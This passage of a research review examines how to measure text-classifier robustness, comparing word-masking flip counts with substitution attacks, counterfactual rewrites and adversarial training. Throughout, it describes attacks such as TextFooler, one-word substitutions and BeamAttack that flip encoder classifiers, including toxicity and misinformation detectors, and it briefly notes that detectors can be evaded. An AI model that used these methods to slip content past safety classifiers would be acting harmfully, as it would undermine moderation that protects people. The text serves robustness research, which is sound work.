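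In *X-MuTeST*, Rehman, Kasu and colleagues (2026) masked the five top-ranked tokens in the inputs to hate-speech classifiers built on XLM-R and on MuRIL, an encoder for Indian languages. Their Telugu comments average 6.5 words and their English ones 19.2, so five tokens can be most of a Telugu comment but a small part of an English one. Masking a fixed number of tokens is also a poor way to compare encoders, because their tokenizers can split the same text differently.

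Tests that replace words have given mixed results for the multilingual encoders mBERT and XLM-R. Manafi and Krishnaswamy (2024), in *Cross-Lingual Transfer Robustness to Lower-Resource Languages on Adversarial Datasets*, altered test texts for 13 pairs of languages and measured how well the models recognised names and chose titles. On average, mBERT seemed more robust than XLM-R, although XLM-R coped better with random replacements of people's names. In *Experiments with adversarial attacks on text genres* (2021), an XLM-R classifier resisted the replacement of keywords, to which older feature-based classifiers were very sensitive, but the substitution attack TextFooler could still make it misclassify texts. That study measured robustness by the number of texts an attack caused to be misclassified, regardless of how many words it changed in each.

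## Counting substitutions and rewrites instead of masks

Masking a word mainly removes evidence for a label. Replacing it with another word can also add evidence for a different label, so a single replacement may change a prediction that would stay the same even with many words masked. Most tests of how well text classifiers resist attack count replacements, and usually require that the text keep its meaning.

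### When replacements need fewer words, and when they need more

In the toy restaurant classifier, "great" has weight +2, "decent" and "food" +1 each, and "poor" −2.5. The review "decent food, great service" scores +4. Masking all four words lowers the score to 0, which still counts as positive, so this is a never-flipping text. Replacing "great" with "poor" lowers the score to −0.5, so one substitution flips the label. Masking a word of weight w changes the score by −w, while replacing it with a word of weight v changes it by v − w.

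The new label is correct, however, because the review now complains about the service. The change is a good explanation of the prediction, but it doesn't show a weakness, since a classifier that kept its old label would be wrong. *A Comparative Analysis of Counterfactual Explanation Methods for Text Classifiers* (McAleese and Keane, 2024) gives the example of "I loved the movie" and "I hated the movie", where the label depends on the verb. A substitution attack must therefore preserve the true label. Researchers usually approximate this by allowing only replacements that fit the sentence and stay close to its meaning.

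Such limits can push the count above the minimum flip count k*. Suppose the only replacements allowed are "good" (+1.5) for "great", "passable" (+0.5) for "decent" and "bad" (−3.1) for "poor". The six-word review "poor drinks, decent food, great service" starts at +1.5, and masking "great" alone flips it. Any two replacements leave the total at 0.4 or more, while all three bring it to −0.1 and flip the prediction. Each added limit rules out some possible texts, so it can raise the substitution minimum or make a flip impossible, but it cannot lower the minimum.

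### What successful attacks leave out

The usual measure is the attack success rate, the share of correctly classified texts that an attack flips. Many studies also report the average share of words changed in successful attacks. Others report the success rate within a fixed number of changes, which is the substitution version of F(b), the share of texts flipped within a masking budget b.

Xu, Alnegheimish and colleagues (2024) noticed in *Single Word Change is All You Need* that many successful attacks had changed only one word. They tested three existing attacks (TextFooler, BAE and CLARE) and their own attack, which is limited to changing one word, on BERT classifiers of news topics and film reviews. The last column of the table is the product of the two before it.

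| Texts | Attack | Texts flipped | Successes that changed one word | Texts flipped with one word (calculated) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AG News | TextFooler | 65.2% | 17.0% | 11% |
| AG News | BAE | 19.3% | 35.8% | 7% |
| AG News | CLARE | 84.4% | 38.6% | 33% |
| AG News | One-word attack | 82.7% | 100% | 83% |
| Film reviews | TextFooler | 72.4% | 49.2% | 36% |
| Film reviews | BAE | 41.3% | 66.6% | 28% |
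| Film reviews | CLARE | 90.0% | 66.2% | 60% |
| Film reviews | One-word attack | 93.5% | 100% | 94% |

Each figure in the last column is a lower bound on the share of texts that one replacement can flip. The one-word attack shows that at least 83% of the news items are this fragile, although TextFooler's results suggest only about a tenth. For comparison, deleting the best single word flipped only 26.4% of film-review sentences in Zhou and Shah's test of a RoBERTa classifier.

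Some of these flips are legitimate because the replacement changed what the text says. Human annotators judged that 87% of the news items and 93% of the film reviews altered by the one-word attack kept their original label. If those shares hold for all the successful attacks, replacing one word wrongly flips the prediction for about 72% of the news items and 87% of the reviews.

The table also shows why counting only successes is misleading. On film reviews, two thirds of BAE's successes changed one word, compared with half of TextFooler's, but TextFooler flipped more texts with one word. BAE's share is higher because BAE fails on most texts and the share excludes those failures.

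Leaving out failed attacks also distorts comparisons between classifiers, just as leaving out texts that never flip does for masks. Suppose an attack flips all 100 test texts for model A, 50 of them with one change and 50 with five. For model B, it flips the first 50 with one change and never flips the other 50. The average number of changes over successful attacks is 3 for model A and 1 for model B, so model B looks three times as fragile, although it resists the attack at least as well on every text. Reporting the success rate at each number of changes avoids this.

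### How many words can flip a text

Xu and colleagues also ask how many different words could do the damage. Let D⁺ be the set of texts that the classifier labels correctly, and V its vocabulary. For a word w in V, the single-word flip capability κ(w) is the share of texts in D⁺ whose label becomes wrong when w replaces one of their words, in at least one position. The robustness score ρ is the share of all pairs of a text and a word for which no position produces a flip. It follows that

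ρ = 1 − (1/|V|) Σ κ(w), summed over all w in V,

or 1 minus the average capability.

For example, suppose there are two texts and a vocabulary of four words. The first word can flip both texts, the second can flip one, and the other two can flip neither. The capabilities are 1, 0.5, 0 and 0, so ρ is 1 − 0.375 = 0.625. Both texts have a substitution minimum of 1. If the second word could flip neither text, ρ would rise to 0.75, but both minimums would still be 1. A high ρ therefore means that few words can flip a text on their own, not that a flip takes many words.

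Neither measure considers fluency or meaning. Both also treat every entry in BERT's vocabulary as a word, including pieces of words.

Xu and colleagues measured κ exactly for BERT by trying every vocabulary entry in every position, which took 197 hours on one graphics processor for AG News and 115 hours for film reviews. ρ was 90.9% for news and 83.8% for film reviews. The vocabulary has about 30,000 entries, so roughly 2,700 of them could flip the prediction for an average news item and 4,900 for an average film review. The top 0.1% of entries could flip as many as 38.7% of the news items and 49.4% of the reviews. For example, adding the word "online" often made the classifier label business news as technology news.

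Their other tests used a faster search that skips unpromising replacements. Missed flips count as resistance, so the search gives an upper bound on ρ. Its estimates for the same two classifiers were 91.5% and 86.4%, fairly close to the exact values.

The next table compares BERT with DistilBERT on test texts. A more robust classifier should have a higher ρ and a lower success rate for the one-word attack.

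| Dataset | ρ, BERT | ρ, DistilBERT | Attack success, BERT | Attack success, DistilBERT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AG News | 90.1% | 91.6% | 82.7% | 89.9% |
| Film reviews (MR) | 77.2% | 72.7% | 93.5% | 73.2% |
| SST-2 | 76.6% | 74.3% | 82.1% | 85.1% |
| Hate speech | 71.4% | 72.9% | 92.1% | 94.2% |

The two measures agree on which encoder is more robust only for SST-2, where both favour BERT. Some of the differences could be due to chance, but the 20-point gap in attack success on film reviews is too large for that, and BERT has the better ρ there. The measures disagree partly because an attack needs only one suitable word per text, while ρ depends on the whole vocabulary. The attack must also keep a sentence-similarity score above 0.8, whereas ρ includes replacements that turn the text into nonsense.

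ρ and attack success rate also differ in scale. When Xu and colleagues retrained BERT on news items with single words replaced, ρ rose only from 90.1% to 94.1%, but the success rate of their attack fell from 82.7% to 33.7%. In the journal version (2025), BERT's ρ rose across the four datasets by an average of 14.6 points on training texts and 8.7 points on test texts. On film reviews, the retrained BERT's ρ was 99.8% on training texts but 83.1% on test texts, so much of its resistance did not carry over to new reviews.

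### BeamAttack and the order of three classifiers

In *Robustness of Misinformation Classification Systems to Adversarial Examples Through BeamAttack*, Fazla, Krauter and colleagues (2025) compare classifiers by the number of words changed. They attacked a recurrent network (a BiLSTM), BERT and RoBERTa on five tasks, such as spotting propaganda and checking claims against Wikipedia. Their beam search could replace, delete or keep each word, and changed the prediction on 97% of texts.

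They report that most successful cases changed a single word. However, other figures in the paper imply about 2,350 single-word substitutions among 6,503 successes, or 36%. Unless many of the remaining cases are single deletions, one word was the most common number of changes but not the majority.

The recurrent network had the most cases with one to three changes, followed by BERT and then RoBERTa. The order was reversed for cases with four or more changes. The attack's success rates imply about 2,100 to 2,200 successes for each classifier, so a classifier with fewer cases at one to three changes must have more at four or more. The two orderings are therefore a single finding, which indicates that flipping RoBERTa's predictions took more changes.

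That doesn't show that RoBERTa is the more robust encoder, because its classifier had gone through adversarial training (further training on attacked texts) and the other two had not. For fact checking, the search also kept 60 candidates at each step for RoBERTa but only 10 for the other two, and a wider search can find flips with fewer changes. The search also usually collected ten flips and kept the one closest in meaning to the original, which may not be the one with the fewest changes.

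On average, 4.8% of the words in a news article were changed, or about 15 words in an article of average length (314 words). (The paper's main text gives the average length as 1,972 words, but its table of datasets lists that figure as characters.) An average this far above one word suggests that a minority of articles needed many changes.

Many of the counts may not describe valid attacks. Human judges in a shared task examined a sample of the altered texts and found that 7% preserved the original meaning, 63% changed it and 30% were nonsense. In one case, "Rage Against the Machine stopped being together" became "Rage Against the Machine stopped being pants". The sample came only from the fact-checking task, and 96% of it from attacks on RoBERTa, so the share that preserved the meaning may be higher elsewhere. On the same task and classifier, an automatic measure of meaning preservation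 gave the attack an average of 0.84 out of 1, so a high score does not guarantee that a text kept its meaning.

### Minimal rewrites as explanations

A rewrite meant as an explanation, called a counterfactual, may change the text's meaning, but it should change few words and read naturally. Ross, Marasović and Peters (2020), in *Explaining NLP Models via Minimal Contrastive Editing (MiCE)*, produce one by masking part of the text and having a language model fill the gaps.

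Their method ranks the tokens by gradient and masks a share of them, starting with the highest-ranked. T5, a language model trained to fill gaps, then writes new text for the masked parts, given the label the new text should have. A binary search over shares from 0% to 55% lowers the share if the classifier switches to that label and raises it otherwise. The method allows up to three rounds of editing.

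One example is a reading-comprehension question about how Ann will travel to Linda's home. The classifier answers "by train" because a letter mentions meeting her at the train station. The rewrite changes "the train station" to "your home on foot" and "town" to "house", and the answer becomes "on foot".

Ross and colleagues tested the method on classifiers built on RoBERTa-large. They measured the size of an edit as the smallest number of word insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn the original text into the edited one, divided by the length of the original.

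| Dataset | Labels flipped | Average edit | Labels flipped, random masking | Average edit, random masking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB film reviews | 100% | 17.3% | 100% | 25.7% |
| Newsgroup posts, six topics | 99.2% | 26.1% | 96.8% | 37.8% |
| RACE reading comprehension | 91.5% | 33.1% | 79.9% | 44.0% |

In a further test on IMDB, T5 received no label, either in training or when filling the gaps. The method still flipped 99.4% of the reviews, but the average edit grew from 17.3% to 36.9%. The method still used gradients to choose which tokens to mask, so the difference comes from the text T5 added.

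These figures are upper bounds, and probably loose ones. With four halvings, the search can mask no less than about 3.4% of the tokens, or eight in an average IMDB review, although the edit can be smaller if T5 restores some of the original words. Binary search also assumes that masking more never makes a flip harder, which may not be true. Most importantly, T5 has to write fluent text, which can raise the count considerably.

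How well the search works can matter more than which words it may use. McAleese and Keane compared two substitution methods on a BERT classifier, each limited to changing 30% of the tokens. HotFlip can choose any token in the vocabulary, while CLOSS chooses only tokens that are plausible under a language model. An exact search over the whole vocabulary would flip at least as many predictions as CLOSS, but HotFlip flipped only 63% on SST-2 sentences, compared with 96% for CLOSS. HotFlip's search therefore missed a possible flip in at least 33% of the sentences.

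They also asked GPT-4-Turbo to rewrite the texts without access to the classifier. With the simpler of two prompts, its rewrites flipped the prediction for 88% of the SST-2 sentences but only 42% of the examples in QNLI, where the task is to judge whether a sentence answers a question. Wang, Wang and Feldhus (2026) report in *iFlip* that a language model's single attempts often fail to change the label. They found that repeated attempts with feedback, such as the classifier's confidence, balanced flipping the label and keeping the edit small better than three earlier methods did.

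### Asking a language model for its own smallest change

One can also use a language model as the classifier and prompt it for an edit to the text that would have changed its answer. Giving the model the edited text in a new conversation tests whether the edit works. Judging whether the edit is the smallest possible is harder, because the true minimum is usually unknown for ordinary text.

Mayne, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries*, avoided this problem by using small tables of data written out as text. In one task, the model predicts from a person's age and education whether they earn more than $50,000. The three datasets each had two to four features and fewer than 2,000 possible cases, so the researchers could ask the model about every case and find the closest one with a different answer. They measured closeness by scaling the change in each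 feature to its range and averaging over the features, so their minimum is a distance, not a count of changed features.

They tested seven models released in 2024 and 2025. When asked just for a change that would flip the answer, the models usually gave one that worked but was much larger than necessary. OpenAI's o3 always succeeded, but on house prices its changes overshot the minimum by an average of 42% of the largest possible distance. In 46% of cases where it had to raise a price prediction above $1.5 million, it proposed the largest house in the dataset, with the most rooms and floors. Across all models and datasets, only 2.9% of the proposed changes were the smallest possible.

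When prompted for the smallest change, the models gave the true minimum 14.9% of the time, but many of their other changes no longer flipped the answer. On the income task, the average success rate fell from 97% to 36%. In a separate test, o3 always picked the closest of four cases, so poor arithmetic doesn't explain this. Unstable answers don't explain it either, at least for Llama 3.3 70B on the income task, where 91.4% of the failed changes also failed under 50 rewordings of the question. Mayne and colleagues suggest that the models do not try to predict their own answers. Telling one model to do so raised its success rate only from 21.4% to 23.3%.

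*An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues, 2026) used real texts and found better results for large models. Ten Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 models were asked to make the smallest edit to each film review or sentence pair that would change the model's own answer. On film reviews, the success rate rose from 3% for the smallest Llama model to 82% for the largest, and from 17% to 94% for Qwen. Across all settings, each doubling in model size was associated with a rise of about 12 percentage points in the success rate. Mayne and colleagues, by contrast, found no clear relationship between a model's general ability and its performance.

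The two studies may conflict less than they seem. In the film-review test, the largest Llama model's edits amounted to about 12% of the text and the largest Qwen model's to about 22%. Kalyvas and colleagues did not compute the minimum, and warn against reading "minimal" as the smallest possible edit. Replacing every word of praise in a review with a complaint will usually flip the answer, even if changing one or two would have been enough. So a high success rate on reviews is compatible with the overshooting that Mayne and colleagues found.

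Prompting the model to list the important words first, and then to change only those, gave the smallest edits in 15 of 20 combinations of model and dataset, but it did not consistently raise the success rate. For the largest Qwen model on film reviews, edits shrank from 22% to 11% of the text, while the success rate fell from 94% to 83%.

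## When a high count means robustness and when it does not

A low flip count is direct evidence of fragility, because if masking one word changes a classifier's label, the label depended on that word. A high count is weaker evidence of robustness, because a classifier can also keep its label for reasons unrelated to the text.

### One word in a news item

Crothers and colleagues give an example from AG News, an item about a recall vote on Venezuela's President Chávez that mentions a possible effect on the oil market. A BERT classifier labels it world news. A substitution attack that replaces "vote" with "election" changes the label to business news, and so does masking "vote" with the unknown-word token.

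"Election" is about as typical of world news as "vote", so the label probably changed because "vote" was missing rather than because the substitute added evidence for business. The minimum flip count of 1 therefore correctly indicated that an attacker needed to change only one word. Crothers and colleagues argue that masking is a simple attack whenever it leaves the true label unchanged. On this view, it is arguably a strength of their RoBERTa toxicity classifier that masking never flipped its label for most Wikipedia comments.

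The example is a single text chosen as an illustration, so it doesn't show how often a prediction that changes after one word is masked also changes after one word is substituted.

### The gap between the top two labels

A more general argument starts from the raw scores that a classifier computes for each label before converting them to probabilities. Let a be the predicted label and z_a its score on the full text. Let γ be the gap between z_a and the next highest score. Masking some words changes the score of each label j by Δ_j. For label j to catch up with a,

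z_j + Δ_j ≥ z_a + Δ_a, and therefore Δ_j − Δ_a ≥ z_a − z_j ≥ γ.

The prediction can flip only if the gap between the two scores shrinks by at least its original size. Kalita and Singh (2026) prove this for image classifiers in *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?*, but the proof holds for any change to any input.

The inequality also gives a lower bound on the flip count. Let D be the most that masking one more word can narrow the gap, regardless of which words are already masked. After k masks the gap is at least γ − kD, so flipping the label requires k ≥ γ/D. For example, if the gap is 4 and no mask narrows it by more than 0.8, a flip takes at least five masks. In practice D is hard to find, because redundant evidence can make a word's effect much larger once other words are masked.

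A high count can therefore come from a large gap or from small effects of single masks. A large gap also helps against substitutions, but small masking effects may not, because a substitute can add evidence for another label. For example, if masking a word moves a classifier's scores by at most 0.8, replacing it with a word the attacker chooses might move them by 3. Two substitutions could then overcome a gap of 4 and change the prediction.

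The size of the gap is closely related to confidence, so a high count may add little information beyond the classifier's probabilities. Kalita and Singh tested this on images. They made six mild changes to each image, such as a slight rotation or blur, and recorded how often the label stayed the same. They then used AUROC to measure how well this stability separated correct predictions from wrong ones. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen correct prediction scores higher than a randomly chosen wrong one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

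Confidence alone had an average AUROC of 0.876 across 16 combinations of network and dataset, compared with 0.700 for label stability. In a further analysis of predictions made with at least 90% confidence, the AUROC for stability was only 0.508. Stability and the gap had an average correlation of 0.55, which fell to 0.07 after Kalita and Singh controlled for confidence. These tests concern correctness under mild changes rather than the targeted masking used for a flip count. But Nguyen found a close link between confidence and switching point on film reviews, which suggests that confidence may explain much of a text's flip count too.

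Kalita and Singh also turn the inequality into a statistical guarantee that could apply to masking. For each of 999 unlabelled texts, one would find the largest change in scores that masking any one or two words can cause, measured as √2 times the length of the vector of changes. At a 5% error level, the threshold is the 950th smallest of these values. A new text from the same source is certified if its gap exceeds the threshold. The probability that a new text is certified and masking one or two of its words still changes the prediction is at most 5%.

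Each new text needs only one classifier call, whereas checking every set of one or two words can take thousands. But the 5% applies to all texts, including those without certificates. If only one text in ten received a certificate, up to half of the certified texts could still flip. The guarantee held in all 84 of Kalita and Singh's runs on images. Masking words can change scores much more than slightly blurring an image, so the threshold for text might be too high to certify many predictions.

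### Whether the true label should survive

A flip is an error only if the masked text should have kept its original label. Masking "idiot" in the comment "Thanks for fixing the dates, you idiot" removes the insult, so a toxicity classifier should switch to "not toxic", and a flip count of 1 is not a weakness. A classifier that still labels the masked comment toxic may have a higher count, but it is worse. For the comment "Thanks for fixing the dates", a higher count is better because no mask should change the label to "toxic".

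| Text | True label after masking important words | Meaning of a flip |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless comment | Almost always still harmless | An error |
| Toxic comment | Often harmless | Often the correct response |
| News item | Usually the same topic until little text is left | An error at first, hard to judge later |
| Film review, positive or negative | Often no clear opinion | Hard to judge, since neither label fits |

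A stricter count could include this condition by measuring the fewest masks that make a correct prediction wrong. Suppose the classifier also labels the first comment "not toxic" when "fixing" and "dates" are hidden and "idiot" is still visible. The minimum flip count is 1, but the fewest masks that cause an error may be 2. The stricter count is never lower than the ordinary one, because it excludes some flips and adds none. But people must judge the masked texts, and they may disagree when most words are missing.

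Airline tweets show the same difference between reasonable and unreasonable flips. In *SMAB*, Pandey, Vashistha and colleagues (2025) estimated how likely a sentiment classifier's label is to change when a language model replaces a given word. On a scale from 0 to 1, "exceptional" scored 0.62 and "creepy" 0.76, but a meaningless user name at the end of a complaint scored 0.93. The label should not depend on a user name, though it can correctly change when "exceptional" is replaced. The user name's score may be too high, however, because the method gives the maximum score to any trial with a flip, and a random name probably occurs in few tweets.

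### Classifiers that respond too little

A classifier that gives every text the same label never changes its prediction, however many words are masked, so its count has no upper limit. Such a classifier can still have high accuracy when one label is much more common. On the Wikipedia comments, one that always predicts "not toxic" would be about 91% accurate, but its F1 score averaged over the two labels would be only 0.48, compared with about 0.90 for the BERT and RoBERTa classifiers.

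Trained classifiers can have a milder form of this fault. Feng, Wallace and colleagues (2018), in *Pathologies of Neural Models Make Interpretations Difficult*, repeatedly removed the least important word from a text while the prediction stayed the same. Crothers and colleagues note that the remaining words no longer meant anything to human readers. A flip search usually works in the opposite order, hiding the most important words first, but this procedure shows how little text a prediction may need.

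In a similar case, Crothers and colleagues cut a film-review excerpt down to the single word "words", and the classifier still gave it a positive score of almost 95%. Nobody could tell from that one word whether the critic liked the film, so a score near 50% would be more sensible. Measured by flip count, however, keeping the positive prediction is the best possible result.

Kalita and Singh found that many predictions on a set of retinal scans were stable but wrong. Seven networks classified only 57% to 66% of the scans correctly, but on average their predictions stayed the same under 91% to 94% of six mild changes to the images. One of the six had no effect on these small images, which raised the stability figures somewhat. Correcting for differences in how common each disease was in the training and test data closed about 40% of the gap between stability and accuracy.

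A test of robustness therefore needs edits that should change the label as well as edits that should not. For "decent food, great service", a good classifier should keep its label when "decent" becomes "good" and change it when both adjectives become "terrible". Masking doesn't test either case cleanly, because it removes information and often leaves the text without a clear correct label.

### What adversarial training changes

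If flip counts measure robustness, training a classifier to resist attacks should raise them. Yoo and Qi tested a related prediction in *Towards Improving Adversarial Training of NLP Models* (2021). They trained BERT and RoBERTa for one pass on ordinary data, then for three passes on that data plus attacked texts equal in number to 20% of the training set. Their attack, A2T, replaces important words with near-synonyms. They repeated each training run with three random seeds and attacked 1,000 test texts per dataset.

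The table shows the success of two attacks alongside AOPC, the average drop in the label's probability as LIME's top-ranked words are deleted. The first figure is for ordinary training and the second is for training with A2T. Neither type of training used TextFooler.

| Encoder and texts | AOPC | A2T success | TextFooler success |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, IMDB | 7.78 → 10.74 | 42.9% → 12.7% | 85.0% → 66.0% |
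| BERT, film-review sentences | 33.43 → 34.25 | 20.9% → 13.2% | 91.6% → 90.6% |
| BERT, Yelp | 12.78 → 13.18 | 25.4% → 11.5% | 55.9% → 57.9% |
| RoBERTa, IMDB | 0.35 → 0.43 | 34.3% → 12.4% | 95.2% → 82.4% |
| RoBERTa, film-review sentences | 0.01 → 0.45 | 18.6% → 12.1% | 94.4% → 91.0% |
| RoBERTa, Yelp | −1.09 → −1.01 | 19.9% → 7.6% | 74.5% → 68.7% |

AOPC rose in every row, so removing the top words lowered the probabilities slightly more after the training. Yoo and Qi count this as a gain in interpretability. The classifiers also resisted most attacks better than before, although the rise would suggest a loss of robustness if AOPC were read as a measure of it. Four of the six rises are below half a point and could be due to chance. The clearest case is BERT on IMDB, which became more sensitive to missing words and much harder to attack with word substitutions. This is only indirect evidence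 about flip counts, because AOPC can rise while they stay the same.

RoBERTa was more vulnerable than BERT in 13 of 18 combinations of attack and sentiment dataset, which seems to contradict the robustness reading. Its AOPC with ordinary training was close to zero, which should make it look far more robust than BERT. Yoo and Qi suspect that some of these attacks changed the true label, in which case a better classifier would correctly change its prediction and the attack would count as a success.

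RoBERTa's AOPC figures also call for caution. Zhou and Shah's RoBERTa classifier changed its label on film-review sentences after an average of 28% of the words were removed in the order LIME ranked them. That is hard to reconcile with an AOPC of 0.01 on similar sentences after up to ten removals. A difference in how the two studies applied LIME to RoBERTa might explain the discrepancy.

Crothers and colleagues directly measured how adversarial training affects flips. They retrained BERT and RoBERTa on four datasets with each of four attacks, which gave 32 classifiers. Half of the texts in each training set were attacked texts. The table compares the mean fraction of tokens masked before a flip on unattacked texts. Each range covers the four retrained classifiers.

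| Dataset | BERT, before | BERT, retrained | RoBERTa, before | RoBERTa, retrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 50.9% | 50.1–54.6% | 54.5% | 50.8–58.0% |
| Climate tweets | 32.2% | 30.6–34.2% | 27.8% | 27.6–31.2% |
| Wikipedia toxicity | 69.6% | 35.7–58.8% | 88.2% | 38.7–72.0% |
| Civil Comments | 89.7% | 19.5–67.9% | 95.0% | 13.1–39.7% |

Crothers and colleagues conclude that adversarial training has no consistent effect across datasets. On the toxicity data, though, the fraction fell for all 16 retrained classifiers, by 11 to 82 percentage points. On the other two datasets it changed by less than four points in either direction.

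The mean fraction masked fell most for RoBERTa on Civil Comments, dropping from 95% to 13% on ordinary comments after training on texts from an attack called HotFlip. A text whose prediction never flips counts as fully masked, so at most 13% of these comments can still have been impossible to flip, compared with 94% before. The retrained classifier seems easy to flip on ordinary comments but almost impossible to flip on attacked ones, where the mean fraction was 99%.

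As with the Wikipedia comments, the label the classifier gives to nearly empty texts could explain both figures. If most attacked comments were toxic ones altered to pass as harmless, training on them may have taught the classifier to label a row of unknown-word tokens "toxic". This too is a conjecture, but if it is right, the counts changed mainly because the classifier responded differently to those tokens, and they would not show whether it had become better at resisting attacks.

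### Masking as a detector of altered texts

Masking is more clearly useful for detecting texts that someone has already attacked. Before retraining, the predictions of Crothers and colleagues' classifiers changed after fewer masks on successfully attacked texts than on ordinary ones in 29 of 32 combinations of classifier and attack. For BERT on SST-2, the mean fraction of words masked to change the prediction was 12% on texts altered by TextFooler and 51% on ordinary texts.

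The prediction on an attacked text may be easy to reverse because many attacks stop as soon as the label changes, when the wrong label is only slightly ahead. Suppose the original label leads by 4 points and each word substitution reduces that lead by 1.5. The third substitution puts the wrong label ahead by 0.5, so masking any one of the three new words may be enough to restore the original label.

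Tuck and Verma (2025), in *Guided Perturbation Sensitivity (GPS)*, masked 20 words of each text, one at a time, and measured how far each mask moved the encoder's average vector for the text, using cosine distance. They tested RoBERTa and DeBERTaV3 with three datasets and three attacks. When they chose the words by gradients, the average distance was 0.028 for attacked texts and 0.014 for ordinary ones. The ratio of the two distances was nearly the same for randomly chosen words (1.88) as for words chosen by gradients (1.93), so the instability was not confined to the words that mattered most for the prediction.

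Tuck and Verma then trained a small recurrent network to recognize attacked texts from these distances and the words' importance scores. With gradient rankings, its accuracy ranged from 75.5% to 96.8%, where guessing would give 50%. All five results below 85% were for BERT-Attack, which uses a language model to choose substitutes that fit the context. Masking five words gave over 98% of the performance of masking 50. The detector transferred well between most attacks, but when they trained it on misspellings and tested it on BERT-Attack, its F1 score was only 0.649.

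Two other recent detectors use masks. *RTD-Guard* (2026) masks the words that a pretrained network scores as most likely to be replacements, and flags the text if the classifier's confidence changes by more than a threshold. *Exploring Gradient-Guided Masked Language Model to Detect Textual Adversarial Attacks* (2025) uses a language model to refill the masked positions. Refilling an attacked word tends to bring the text closer to ordinary language, which gives a different signal from refilling a word in unaltered text.

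Kalita and Singh found a similar advantage for stability when an attack had made confidence misleading. At their smallest attack strength, stability under mild changes separated ordinary images from attacked ones with an AUROC of 0.83, compared with 0.37 for confidence. An attacker who also optimized for stability could evade the detector, although this attack succeeded much less often.

A detector of this kind has a different purpose from a flip count on ordinary texts. Tuck and Verma included only successful attacks, so their results show how texts behave after a classifier has failed, but not which texts or classifiers would have resisted. An ordinary review with mixed opinions can also lie close to the boundary and look suspicious even if no one has changed it.

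### Whether masking predicts resistance

Two studies suggest that the way a text's label responds to altered words gives some indication of how easy the text is to attack. One of them, *PivotAttack* (Liang, Xiao and colleagues, 2026), found that skipping texts whose labels rarely changed under random masking raised a substitution attack's success rate from 13.8% to 15.2% on Yelp and from 47.9% to 49.8% on film-review sentences. Gains this small could be due to chance, and random masking does not find the fewest words that flip a label.

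Pandey and colleagues tested their word scores on 1,800 texts. Of 104 words with a sensitivity above 0.9, about 83 flipped the label in at least one text when a language model substituted another word. This test is lenient because a word that occurs in many texts counts even if replacing it flips the label in only one. They also report that using the scores to guide attacks on language models raised the success rate by 15.58%. But they estimated sensitivity using substitute words, so these results don't show that masking with a placeholder would work as well.

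No published study seems to have tested whether flip counts from masking predict resistance to substitution attacks. A study could find the flip counts of several hundred correctly classified texts, attack the same texts, and check whether those with higher counts need more substitutions. It should compare texts of similar length and classifier confidence, since either could raise both the flip count and the number of substitutions needed. It should also keep texts on which the attack failed, recording them as needing more substitutions than the limit allowed.

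A positive result would justify using counts to compare texts under one classifier. Comparing classifiers would need a further test with many of them, because the label a classifier gives to nearly empty texts can shift its average count. Two encoders, each trained once, would provide only one comparison.

### Checks before calling a count robustness

- Separate the results by original label, and have people judge a sample of the masked texts that flipped. Only flips that turn a correct prediction into a wrong one count against robustness.
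- Run the classifier on texts made entirely of placeholders, at several lengths. If two models give these texts different labels, compare their never-flipping shares before their average counts.
- Look at accuracy for each label, and test edits that reverse a text's meaning. A high count is no advantage if the classifier keeps its label after these edits too.
- Compare models on the same texts, grouped by confidence. If the difference disappears within groups, the counts add little to the probabilities.
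- Repeat the search with another replacement and a stronger ranking, and on several training runs. A difference that changes direction is not yet a finding about the models.
- Attack the same texts with substitutions that preserve meaning, and report how many succeed within each number of changes. If the model with the higher masking count is easier to attack, describe it as less sensitive to masking and leave the word "robust" out.
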